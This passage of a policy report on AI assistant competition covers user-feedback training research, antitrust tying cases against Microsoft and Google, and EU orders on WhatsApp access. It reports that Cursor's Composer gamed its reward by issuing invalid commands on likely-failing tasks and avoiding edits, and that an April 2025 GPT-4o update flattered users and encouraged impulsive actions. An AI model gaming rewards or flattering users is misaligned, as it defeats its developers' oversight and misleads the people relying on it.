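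For the test, they set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 users. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, judged whether the user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one.

| Version of the model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |
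| Trained with general scores | 47.9% |
| Trained with scores based on each user's tastes | 51.3% |

Training on rewrites raised the score by 19.5 points. A version without any feedback gained 13.8 points, though it still benefited from users' requests as examples of what people ask for. Users' reactions added only the remaining 5.7 points.

Knowledge of users' tastes made almost no difference on standard tests, whose questions do not come from users with a history. The model with this knowledge won 77.9% of comparisons on one test, and the version with general scores won 77.0%. On a harder test, they scored 64.3 and 64.4 respectively.

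The feedback also needed heavy filtering. Without a scoring model to remove bad rewrites, the gain on the user test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount of data from ten, so variety among users helps. But 1,268 users is very few for any company with a public assistant, and the experiment did not test whether a million would be better.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, removed the need for rewrites and scores. Their method uses the model's own reaction to a complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to "Is water wet?", gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. The researchers show the model the objection and work out how likely it would then have been to write each word of its original answer. The learning signal for each word is

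log(probability after seeing the objection) − log(probability before)

For example, if the probability of "water" falls from 40% to 2%, the signal is about −3, and training makes the word less likely in that position. If the probability of "YES" does not change, the signal is zero, and training leaves that part of the answer unchanged.

Researchers trained four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller version gained 8.2 points on a general test but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. The other two models mostly gained less than 2 points.

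The conversations came from people using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, yet they improved models from other developers, so a rival that obtained such logs could learn from them. The 14,000 conversations are also very little data compared with what a popular assistant collects. More data might produce larger gains, or the gains might level off quickly. The main comparison was between each model before and after training, so it cannot show which would happen.

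Liu and colleagues were less successful. They used a stronger model than the one in the original conversations to answer requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the complaint. An automated scorer preferred the answer written after reading the complaint in only 19% of cases when the scorer could not see the complaint, and in 48% when it could. Using the content of complaints in training helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones.

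Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scorers are at fault. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked two models to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback. The smaller model fixed 43% of the errors without feedback and 78% with it, while the larger one fixed 86% and 96%. In cases with real complaints, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the feedback and 89% with it. But among the larger model's real cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that version just 34% of the time.

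This is good evidence that automated tests undervalue feedback. It is weaker evidence for the size of the benefit, because the researchers counted an answer as fixed if it did what the feedback asked, which is easier for a model that has read the feedback. Human and automated checks also agreed poorly on the real conversations. The researchers measured corrections to individual answers and did not retrain a model to avoid the same mistakes.

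Better models can correct more of their own mistakes, so they may learn less from each user complaint. The complaints that still help would be about things no model could work out alone. None of these training experiments used a model close to the current frontier.

### Retraining on live use

The commercial coding tool Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests code as a programmer types, and it uses each accepted or rejected suggestion as training feedback. According to Cursor, the training method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so the company must release each new version to collect fresh data. Old logs are much less useful for this method, and a rival could not get the same data by buying them.

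The company later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for new faults before release. In a randomised comparison with live users, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

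These gains are modest, but a company that repeated them several times a month would soon have a noticeably better product. Jackson and colleagues do not report how quickly the gains shrink with repetition. They add that such models are still trained mainly in simulated coding environments. This makes it hard to tell how much live feedback contributed to Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 came close to the leading models on coding tests at a lower cost.

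Composer also learned to exploit the reward system. The company had been discarding sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

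Cursor needed only its own users for this loop, not a search engine or email service. Programmers also give unusually good feedback, because code that doesn't work soon causes trouble for the person who accepted it.

### When users reward the wrong thing

People who ask an assistant for advice may not find out for months whether the advice was good. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

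The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

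A larger company can collect more ratings from its users, which reduces random error but does not correct bias. Suppose 60% of users give a thumbs up to a flattering answer and 50% to an honest one. With 100 ratings of each, the difference could easily be due to chance. With a million of each, it is almost certainly real, and a model trained on those ratings learns more reliably to flatter. The benefit of scale therefore depends on whether users can recognise a good answer, which is easier for a spreadsheet formula than for marriage advice.

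### How much personal context improves answers

An assistant can use a person's records to find facts or to learn their tastes. Only the records can supply the facts, so the benefit of looking them up depends on how often people ask for them and how often the assistant finds the right record.

Jin and colleagues tested whether knowing a user's tastes improves a model's answers. The model summarized each user's preferences from past conversations and was given this summary when answering. In all five versions of the model they tested, the summary made answers more personal, by 1.3 to 7.9 points, but worse at following the user's request, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The overall score rose by 0.5 to 2.9 points in four versions and fell by 1.2 points in the untrained model.

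These gains are small, even though the judging model was given the same history and judged answers by how well they matched it. One reason may be that many people want similar things. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 85% preferred a serious tone and only 5% a casual one, so an assistant with no data about its user will usually get the tone right. Users were split more evenly on length, with 50% wanting full answers and 36% wanting short ones. A new assistant could ask each user which they prefer.

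The summary helped the version of the model trained on rewrites most, making its answers 7.9 points more personal, compared with 1.6 points for the untrained model. Its training data had included summaries of other users, which suggests that using personal context is a skill a model can learn from many people's data. But the evidence is mixed, since the version trained on scores based on users' tastes gained only 1.3 points. If training on many people's data does improve this skill, a company whose assistant handles millions of inboxes would have an advantage over a rival even when a user gives both access to the same emails.

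Personal context can also mislead an assistant. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. Personal data can also be out of date. Google says Gemini's answers may not reflect a deleted or changed email or photo until days later, so Gemini might still make plans around a cancelled booking.

### Substitutes for user data

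Developers without many users can pay people to produce training data. OpenAI begins refining its models with ideal answers written by people or by existing models, and a paid specialist can judge legal or medical answers that most users cannot. Jin and colleagues argue that annotators work on artificial tasks and that their output grows only with the budget. But when they measured the variety of requests, the user dataset WildChat scored 0.865, only slightly more than one annotated dataset at 0.848, while another annotated dataset scored 0.751.

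Synthetic data, which a model or program generates, is cheaper than paid work. Jin and colleagues used it in place of users in one experiment. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to maths problems, in which people had already marked the faulty steps, and simulated a user who pointed out the mistakes without correcting them. Training on these conversations raised the model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulation reduced the need for human work but still relied on the earlier marking. A model trained too heavily on other models' output can also lose accuracy over time, a problem known as model collapse.

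Some tasks can be graded without human judgement. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a developer can create as many such tasks as it can afford to run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts these tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This explains why Cursor does most of its training in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues still see a use for live feedback because it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it". A test can check whether the code runs, but not whether the programmer wanted the assistant to rewrite three other files.

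Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a developer benefit from feedback that someone else collected. If OpenAI's users have taught its model to write better summaries, a rival can train on those summaries. Liu and colleagues' results illustrate why this can work without users. When the stronger model answered from scratch, the scorer preferred its answer to the weaker model's original 86% of the time, even for requests where the original had drawn a complaint. Distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, since the leading developer has no stronger model to copy. The leader can also restrict rivals' access to its model.

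### The argument that data is no barrier to entry

The Mercatus paper, by Abbott and Marar, combines these substitutes into a general case against intervention. It counts a cost of entering a market as a barrier only if the cost delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than they would be if the government intervened. On this view, buying or collecting data is an ordinary investment, like building a factory. Investors have put billions of dollars into independent developers, and developers can license data or use free public datasets.

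Abbott and Marar also note that by November 2024, 17 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. OpenAI took the early lead although Google and Meta had far more user data, much as Google had once overtaken Yahoo. They argue that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it. A face recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one sex or race. Extra data eventually adds little, while the cost of cleaning it keeps rising.

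Abbott and Marar concede that synthetic data cannot fully replace real data, and that more complex models may need larger and more varied human feedback. They also acknowledge that developers have already used much of the public web and that AI now generates more of what appears there. They expect better techniques to make up for this, and cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models matched leading ones at much lower cost and which published its methods.

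Their evidence is strongest for pre-training, where new developers have repeatedly built good models from public text. It is less convincing for feedback. ChatGPT's success against Google shows that a search engine's data was not decisive, but OpenAI also had more assistant users than anyone else, so feedback could still be valuable. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the larger model failed to fix 30% of real complaints when it could not read them and 11% when it could, so some of what users know was hard to replace with a better model alone.

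The paper's argument is weakest for personal context. A new developer can license a newspaper archive, but no data broker sells a person's inbox, so acquiring this data is not comparable to building a factory. Most of the market history in the paper also predates Personal Intelligence. A defender of the paper could reply that users can connect the same inbox to Claude or ChatGPT, but that reply depends on Google giving those assistants equal access.

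## Past tying and bundling cases

Courts and regulators have been deciding for almost thirty years whether platform owners must treat rivals' products as well as they treat their own. Most of the cases concerned browsers, media players, search engines and office software. The authorities usually won, but often so late that the rival had already lost its market or been acquired.

### Microsoft's browser and media player

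In the mid-1990s most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator. Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing software to run in the browser instead of on Windows, which would make it easier for users to switch to another operating system. It began shipping its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows at no extra charge. Microsoft also stopped PC makers from removing Internet Explorer, left it off the list of programs that users could uninstall, and gave internet providers such as AOL a prominent place in Windows if they promoted Internet Explorer over Navigator.

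The US government sued in 1998. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that most of these tactics had illegally protected Microsoft's monopoly in PC operating systems. But it cancelled an order to split the company in two and rejected a finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers. It also sent the tying claim back to the lower court, which had treated the tie as automatically illegal, and told it to weigh the harm against the benefits, because a flat ban could discourage companies from combining software in useful ways. The government then dropped the claim, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the tie itself was illegal.

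Under a settlement approved in 2002, PC makers could install rival browsers and hide Microsoft's, and Microsoft had to publish technical information that other companies' programs needed to work well with Windows. The settlement came too late for Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. By 2002, Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market.

The European Commission tried a more direct remedy for Windows Media Player, which Microsoft also built into Windows. The Commission feared that, with the player on almost every PC, music and film companies would release their files in Microsoft's format and leave rivals such as RealPlayer with less to play. In 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without the player. Microsoft charged the same price for both versions, so PC makers had no reason to choose the one without the player. By 2006 Microsoft had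 sold fewer than 2,000 copies of that version in Europe, compared with more than 35 million of the full one. RealNetworks, the maker of RealPlayer, gained more from a $761 million private settlement with Microsoft in 2005.

### Microsoft Teams and Slack

In 2017 Microsoft added Teams, a workplace messaging and video call program, to its Office subscriptions at no extra charge. Slack, then the best-known workplace messaging service, complained to the European Commission in July 2020. By then Teams had far more users. Slack had reported 12 million daily users in autumn 2019, while Teams had 20 million that November and 75 million the following April.

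Microsoft began selling Office without Teams to new European customers in October 2023, but the Commission thought this was not enough to restore competition. In September 2025 it accepted stronger commitments and closed the case without a fine. Microsoft must offer its office packages without Teams at a larger discount than before for seven years. It must also let rival products work with its office software and let customers move their data out of Teams for ten years. These terms took effect more than eight years after the tie began.

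Slack survived as part of Salesforce, a seller of customer-management software that bought it in 2021 for about $28 billion and now offers it alongside its own products. Langus and Lipatov describe this defence, in which the target of a bundle joins another bundle.

It is unclear from the user numbers how much of Teams' growth came from the tie. The pandemic sent millions of office workers home in early 2020, when they needed video calls more than messaging, and Teams was stronger in calls than Slack. Zoom, a video service sold without an office package, also grew enormously in those months.

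### Android contracts

Phone makers can use the basic Android system for free, but most customers also expect the Play Store, Google's shop for apps. To license it in Europe, phone makers also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for this tie, for paying phone makers and carriers not to install rival search engines, and for stopping phone makers from selling devices that ran modified versions of Android.

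The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022, but found that the Commission had not proved that the payments shut out rivals, and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that amount on 2 July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision, according to PPC Land (2026).

Ending the tie changed little by itself. Google licensed Search and Chrome separately from late 2018, but in February 2020 it was still the default search engine on more than 99% of mobile devices in the United Kingdom. In 2019, after talks with the Commission, Google announced a choice screen, a list of search engines from which buyers of new Android phones pick their default. It began showing the screen in March 2020.

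### What choice screens achieved

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, measured the effect of three attempts to reduce Google's control over Android phones. They compared the change in Google's market share after each attempt with the change over the same period in countries that had not intervened.

| Place | What changed | Whom it reached | Fall in Google's share |
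|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | Choice screen with a regularly changing list | Buyers of new Android phones, during setup | Less than 1 point |
| Russia | Choice screen listing Google, Yandex and Mail.ru | All Android users | More than 10 points |
| Turkey | Contracts that left phone makers free to choose another default | Phone makers | More than 10 points |

The strength of the local rival explains much of the difference. Russians already knew Yandex, which could match Google in quality, whereas no rival to Google in the EEA had a comparable following. The European result is close to the small effect of active choice in Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

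Turkey's remedy worked through phone makers, so it did not depend on users making a choice. Yandex was willing to invest there to replace Google, and users who never change their settings would keep whichever search engine the phone maker had picked. The inattention that usually protects Google could therefore help Yandex. A larger shift away from Google is not necessarily better for users, though, as the American estimates for a Bing default showed.

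The design of the European screen also limited its effect. In a 2023 version of the study, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that Google would have lost about 3 points if the screen had reached every Android phone instead of only new ones, and about the same if the strongest rival in each country had always appeared on it. These figures are approximate because the estimates of the actual effects changed between versions. The earlier estimates were under 2 points for the EEA, 7 for Russia and 12 for Turkey.

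The strongest rival was sometimes missing from Google's choice screen because search engines had to bid for places on it. Ostrovsky (2020), in *Choice Screen Auctions*, showed that charging search engines for each person who chose them favoured those that earned more per user over those that more people wanted. Suppose 5% of people would choose search engine A, which earns €20 from each new user, and 1% would choose B, which earns €30. B can pay more per user, so it wins the place. If they paid each time they appeared on the screen, A would win, because an appearance is worth €1 to A and €0.30 to B. Google made the places free in 2021.

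Since March 2024, the EU has also required choice screens for browsers under the DMA. A University of Antwerp analysis from July 2026, reported by PPC Land, found that the law had moved about six million people to Firefox, while Google kept about 90% of European searches. People who switch to Firefox may still search with Google, which is the browser's default search engine in most of Europe.

### The US ruling against Google Search

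The US Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and a larger group of states sued soon after. On 5 August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results. The department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) gives the government's side of the case and quotes the judge's findings at length.

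Google shared its advertising revenue with browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers in return for being the only default search engine. The payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. Apple's first licence from Google had left it free to install other search engines too, but in 2005 Google began paying for exclusivity because it worried that Yahoo might replace Google. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be able to choose another default without losing the payments, and Google refused.

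On Android, Google both tied its products together and paid phone makers. Phone makers, including Samsung and Motorola, received the Play Store for free, but had to install Chrome and put Google's search bar on the home screen. Separate contracts gave them a share of revenue if they installed no rival search service. They could have declined these contracts, but accepted because they would otherwise have lost too much money. In total, about half of all US searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts.

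User data was central to the ruling. Judge Mehta found that search engines rely on it at every stage, including choosing which web pages to store, interpreting misspelt queries and ranking results. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. It trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect.

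The judge described a loop that resembles the data network effect in economic models. Defaults brought Google more searches, and the data from those searches improved its results. Better results attracted users and advertising revenue, which paid for more defaults. Rivals were stuck in the opposite loop, with too little data to improve their results and too little revenue to bid for defaults.

Judge Mehta also found that a small amount of additional data can make a real difference to a search engine that has little data, which agrees with the Cliqz experiment. He did not quantify the benefit, and Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Bing suggests it may be modest for a larger rival.

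The contracts also discouraged new competitors. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised money, built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries by itself. It closed within four years, partly because it could not get efficient distribution. Investors came to treat search as a "no fly zone". Apple could have built its own search engine, but Google's payments gave it a reason not to.

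### The 2025 remedies and their reach to Gemini

Judge Mehta announced the remedies in September 2025 and issued a six-year final judgment that December. Google may still pay to be the default, but phone and browser makers must be free to change their defaults every year and to set different ones in different places, such as a browser's private mode. Google can no longer require phone makers to install its search or browser apps to get the Play Store, or stop partners from offering rival products.

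Google must also help what the judgment calls "qualified competitors". These companies have to meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to invest and compete in the relevant markets. They are entitled to:

- a one-time copy of certain data from Google's search index
- some of the user data that Google uses to improve its results
- Google's own search results and text advertisements for up to five years, to use while they build their own

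A competitor can use Google's results to answer at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that. This is meant to give newcomers something to offer without making them permanently dependent on Google. Lei and colleagues found a similar risk in China, where a company that relied on the market leader's suggestions learned less from its own users.

The judge refused to order the sale of Chrome, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) notes that he also rejected a possible later sale of Android. He did not ban Google's payments for default placement. A ban might have pushed distributors towards other search engines, but he feared it would harm phone and browser makers that depend on the money. He acknowledged that Google could still outbid everyone, and said he would reconsider if competition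 did not recover.

Judge Mehta saw AI companies as a potential threat to Google's dominance in search, and wanted to stop Google from repeating its search strategy with AI. The limits on exclusive contracts therefore cover the Gemini app and Google Assistant as well as Search and Chrome, as Built In's *AI Saved Google From an Antitrust Breakup. But at What Cost?* explains. Google had itself proposed including AI products in those limits. AI companies that plan to compete in search can also receive the data and search results. But the judge considered AI companies better able to pay for distribution than older search rivals, which made him more willing to let Google's payments continue.

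These terms help most with distribution on other companies' devices. A phone maker can now install ChatGPT beside Gemini without losing its licence for the Play Store. The data provisions concern search, so they do not give rival assistants access to the emails, calendars or photographs in a user's Google account. Google can also still build Gemini into Chrome and its own phones.

The EU has ordered a similar transfer of search data. EU law already required Google to share this data, but PPC Land reports that Google's first version removed 90% to 100% of unique search queries and had no meaningful uptake. A July 2026 decision, issued alongside one on AI assistants, requires Google to include queries, clicks, rankings and the results users saw, after steps to protect users' identities. Sharing is due to begin in January 2027 at a price based mainly on cost. Recipients may use the data to help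 a chatbot find current information on the web, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The remedy could therefore narrow Google's advantage in search without giving rival developers new data to train those models.

### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026, and the Justice Department and states appealed on 3 February. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central argument: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." Google contends that it offered partners the best product at the best price, and that a contract cannot be exclusive if it lets the partner deal with rivals. It also wants the court to count specialised sites such as Expedia as competitors in search, and objects to sharing data and results with AI companies.

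The Justice Department replies that a monopolist with the best product still may not block its rivals' most efficient route to customers. It notes that Google disputes only the browser contracts on appeal and has not challenged the ruling on its contracts with Android phone makers and carriers. In its own appeal, which concerns payments for defaults, the department argues that Judge Mehta should have asked whether competition could recover without a ban on these payments before he considered the harm to Google's partners. It wants the error corrected soon, because Google could use its search profits to defeat AI rivals while they are still a threat. The department has not appealed the decision on Chrome.

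In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*, eight economists, legal experts and technologists support the government's appeal. One of them, the economist Fiona Scott Morton, judges in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) that American and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search "largely without success", and concludes that regulators should act before a market tips.

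The appeals court had not set a date for argument when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October 2026. Both sides had asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are also arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the government's proposals go beyond the judgment.

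In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had illegally tied its advertising exchange to the software that websites use to sell advertising space. In September 2026 she declined to order a sale (Vaheesan, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, 2026) and instead required Google to change its conduct, including by making its advertising products work closely with rivals' products (U.S. Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google*, 2026). Any effect on rivals will take time to appear.

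### How much of the lead came from the contracts

American law does not require a court to separate the lead a monopolist earned from the lead it gained illegally. The government has to show that the conduct reasonably appears capable of contributing significantly to the monopoly. Judge Mehta found that Google's search distribution contracts contributed significantly to its dominance but were not the only reason for it. He declined to calculate how much of Google's data and revenue came from the contracts, because no earlier case had required it.

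That gap still affected the remedies. The judge applied a standard under which more drastic remedies require stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He thought the proof was too weak to justify forcing Google to sell Chrome. A court can therefore be certain that a company broke the law and still leave most of its position intact when quality and exclusion both contribute to its lead.

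Google's early success owed a lot to quality. Even Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which backed the government and wanted stronger remedies, agrees that Google first won the market by building a better search engine. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, but this rise doesn't measure the contracts' effect, because the share might have fallen without them.

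The contracts were found to cover half of all searches, but many of those users would have chosen Google anyway. Allcott and colleagues estimated that Google would keep about 76% of desktop searches if everyone were attentive and informed. If the same proportion applied to the covered half, Google would have kept searches equal to about 38% of the US total and lost about another 12% of the total to rivals. This rough calculation takes today's search engines as they are, so it leaves out what Bing, Neeva or Apple might have built with more users and data over fifteen years. That harm concerned the judge most and is the hardest to estimate.

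### Facebook's combination of data

The closest precedent for cross-product data integration is a German case about the use of data rather than the required installation of a second product. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ruled against the terms that people had to accept to use Facebook. The terms let the company combine users' Facebook data with their data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites. The authority ordered Facebook to stop combining the data without users' voluntary consent.

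The authority treated the terms as exploitation of users, who had no comparable social network to move to, and relied on EU privacy law to show that the terms were unfair. Unlike Condorelli and Padilla's theory of privacy-policy tying, the ruling did not depend on the data shutting out a rival.

A regional court suspended the order against Facebook in 2019 because it doubted that a breach of privacy law was also an abuse of market power. Germany's Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in 2020. It stressed that users had no choice between a more personalised service and one based only on their activity on Facebook itself. It also thought that Facebook's larger store of data could make it harder for rivals to win users away. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that competition authorities may take privacy law into account, and that users must be able to refuse the extra data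 processing without giving up the whole service.

Meta, formerly Facebook, dropped its appeal in October 2024, and the authority closed the case. By then users could keep their Facebook and Instagram data separate and refuse to have data from other sites linked to their accounts. The case changed what Facebook could demand, but separating the data did not move users' friends to another service, and no rival social network appears to have gained from it.

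Regulators have since applied the principle more widely. The DMA requires gatekeepers to obtain consent before combining personal data from their main platforms with data from their other services. In October 2023 the Bundeskartellamt accepted commitments from Google that give users more control over combining data across more than 25 further services, including Gmail and Google Assistant. These rules restrict data combination that people cannot refuse, so they would not prevent an advantage that comes from users willingly connecting their email to an assistant.

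### Tied products that lost

Internet Explorer eventually lost its lead. After defeating Netscape, Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006, much as Prüfer and Schottmüller's model predicts for a leader with no serious competition. Firefox, which grew out of code that Netscape had published, took some of Internet Explorer's users, and Google launched Chrome in 2008. Chrome, which displaced Internet Explorer, also had strong distribution, because Google could advertise it on the most visited page on the web. Microsoft still ships its own browser with Windows and makes Bing the default in it, but Bing has about 6% of US searches, while 20% come through copies of Chrome that people downloaded themselves.

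Windows Media Player lost its importance as people moved their music to Apple's iPod and iTunes, and later watched video on YouTube. No rival had to replace it on the PC for this to happen.

Google's social network, Google+, had almost every advantage that established products can give a new one. Google launched it in 2011, promoted it across its services, and for a time required a Google+ account to comment on YouTube. Many people therefore had accounts, but few used them. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it disclosed that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. People's friends were on Facebook, and Google's data about its users could not make up for that.

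Google+ failed within a few years because people had no reason to return to it. Internet Explorer was useful enough that most people kept it, which made its tie to Windows much more valuable. Chrome did not overtake it until 2012, more than a decade after Internet Explorer had beaten Navigator and four years after AOL stopped developing Netscape's browser.

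## Regulators' cases on AI assistants

The browser, Android and search cases mostly ended too late to help rivals, and European regulators have tried to move faster on AI assistants. By July 2026 they had ordered Meta to readmit other companies' assistants to WhatsApp, and had told Google how to open parts of Android and its search records to competitors. A rival would struggle to replicate WhatsApp, which much of Europe uses every day, or Android, which runs on about 60% of the EU's phones.

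### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

The WhatsApp Business API lets companies connect their own software to WhatsApp. An airline, for example, might use it to send boarding passes and answer passengers. AI developers used it to let people message assistants such as ChatGPT in WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that from 15 January 2026 its terms would exclude general-purpose assistants other than its own, Meta AI. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search service Perplexity lost their WhatsApp users in the EEA on 15 January, according to PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*.

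Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. In July 2025 it opened a case on suspicion that Meta had illegally tied Meta AI to WhatsApp by building it into the app without users asking for it. It added the new terms to the case in November, and in December it imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the AGCM hurried because it thought that the present opportunity to train AI models would not come again, that the use of assistants was growing exponentially, and that only Meta could reach WhatsApp's enormous user base. In January 2026 a case was also opened by the authority in Brazil, where WhatsApp is on 99% of smartphones.

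The European Commission began investigating in December 2025 and warned Meta in February that it might impose interim measures too. Meta let rivals back in for a fee on 4 March and offered them a month of free access in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026), the EU's competition commissioner, said that the fee was economically unsustainable for rivals, so it kept them out just as the ban had. Even a small fee could do this. If Meta charged, say, 5 cents per reply, an assistant that sent someone ten replies a day would owe Meta €15 a month for that person, and most people use assistants without paying.

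On 9 June 2026 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore access to WhatsApp on the old terms, free of charge, until the investigation ends. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports the Commission's provisional findings that Meta has dominated consumer messaging in the EEA since at least January 2023, that it appears to be abusing that position, and that waiting for a final decision could do lasting harm to competition. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

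Meta called the order "regulatory overreach". ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports its complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies would use a paid product for free, at the expense of the many European companies that pay for it. The complaint has some merit. The old terms charged nothing for service messages, the replies a company sends to a customer who has written first, and almost all of an assistant's messages are of this kind. An airline may answer a passenger twice a year, while an assistant may answer the same person twenty times a day. That volume would justify a fee that covered the cost of carrying the messages. The Commission objected to a fee that kept rivals out, but its order sets the price at zero for now.

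### Lost users, lost data and the appeal

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure on the system justified excluding them, and that the fee had given them meaningful access. According to the law firm Steptoe, the theory of harm behind the order is that early access to a channel as large as WhatsApp may determine which assistants gain users and data, and that a remedy imposed years later could not fully undo that advantage.

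The claim about users is better supported than the claim about data. Experiments on language models have found gains from user feedback, but nobody has published a measurement of how quickly those gains level off, so the harm from losing WhatsApp conversations is uncertain. It probably also varies greatly between companies. Luzia, a smaller assistant that began as a WhatsApp contact, would lose much more than ChatGPT, which has its own app and website and a well-known name. The ban brings Meta AI people who would otherwise have asked another assistant, along with the record of what they asked, but it gives Meta AI no view of people's encrypted private messages.

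The legal argument depends on whether rivals must show that they cannot do without WhatsApp. EU law normally requires a dominant company to share a facility only if it is indispensable to competitors. Steptoe explains that the test is easier to meet when a company withdraws access it has already given. The EU's Court of Justice also relaxed the requirement in 2025 for platforms designed for outside companies to use, in a case about Google's refusal to let an app for finding car chargers run on Android Auto. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary on the Italian case, that judgment alone makes Meta's ban a likely breach. Steptoe more cautiously expects the final decision to depend on whether the Business API is indispensable or just attractive, and on whether losing it would eliminate effective competition.

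Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026 (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The appeal does not by itself suspend the order. The Commission has used its power to issue interim orders only once before under the present rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Under the older rules, it issued one in 2001 against IMS Health, a seller of pharmaceutical sales data. The court suspended that order within months because it had serious doubts about the legal case, and the Commission later withdrew it. The order against Meta will lapse by June 2029. The General Court took four years to rule on the Android fine, and at that pace its judgment on WhatsApp would come a year after the order lapsed.

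Even if Meta fully complies with the Commission's order, Meta AI keeps a better position in WhatsApp than its rivals. Users can reach it from several places in the app, while they have to find and add a rival as a contact. The order does not address this difference, but Italy's case does. The measures that the AGCM proposed in November 2025 would have stopped Meta from making its assistant more prominent in WhatsApp to the detriment of competitors.

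### Opening Android to other assistants

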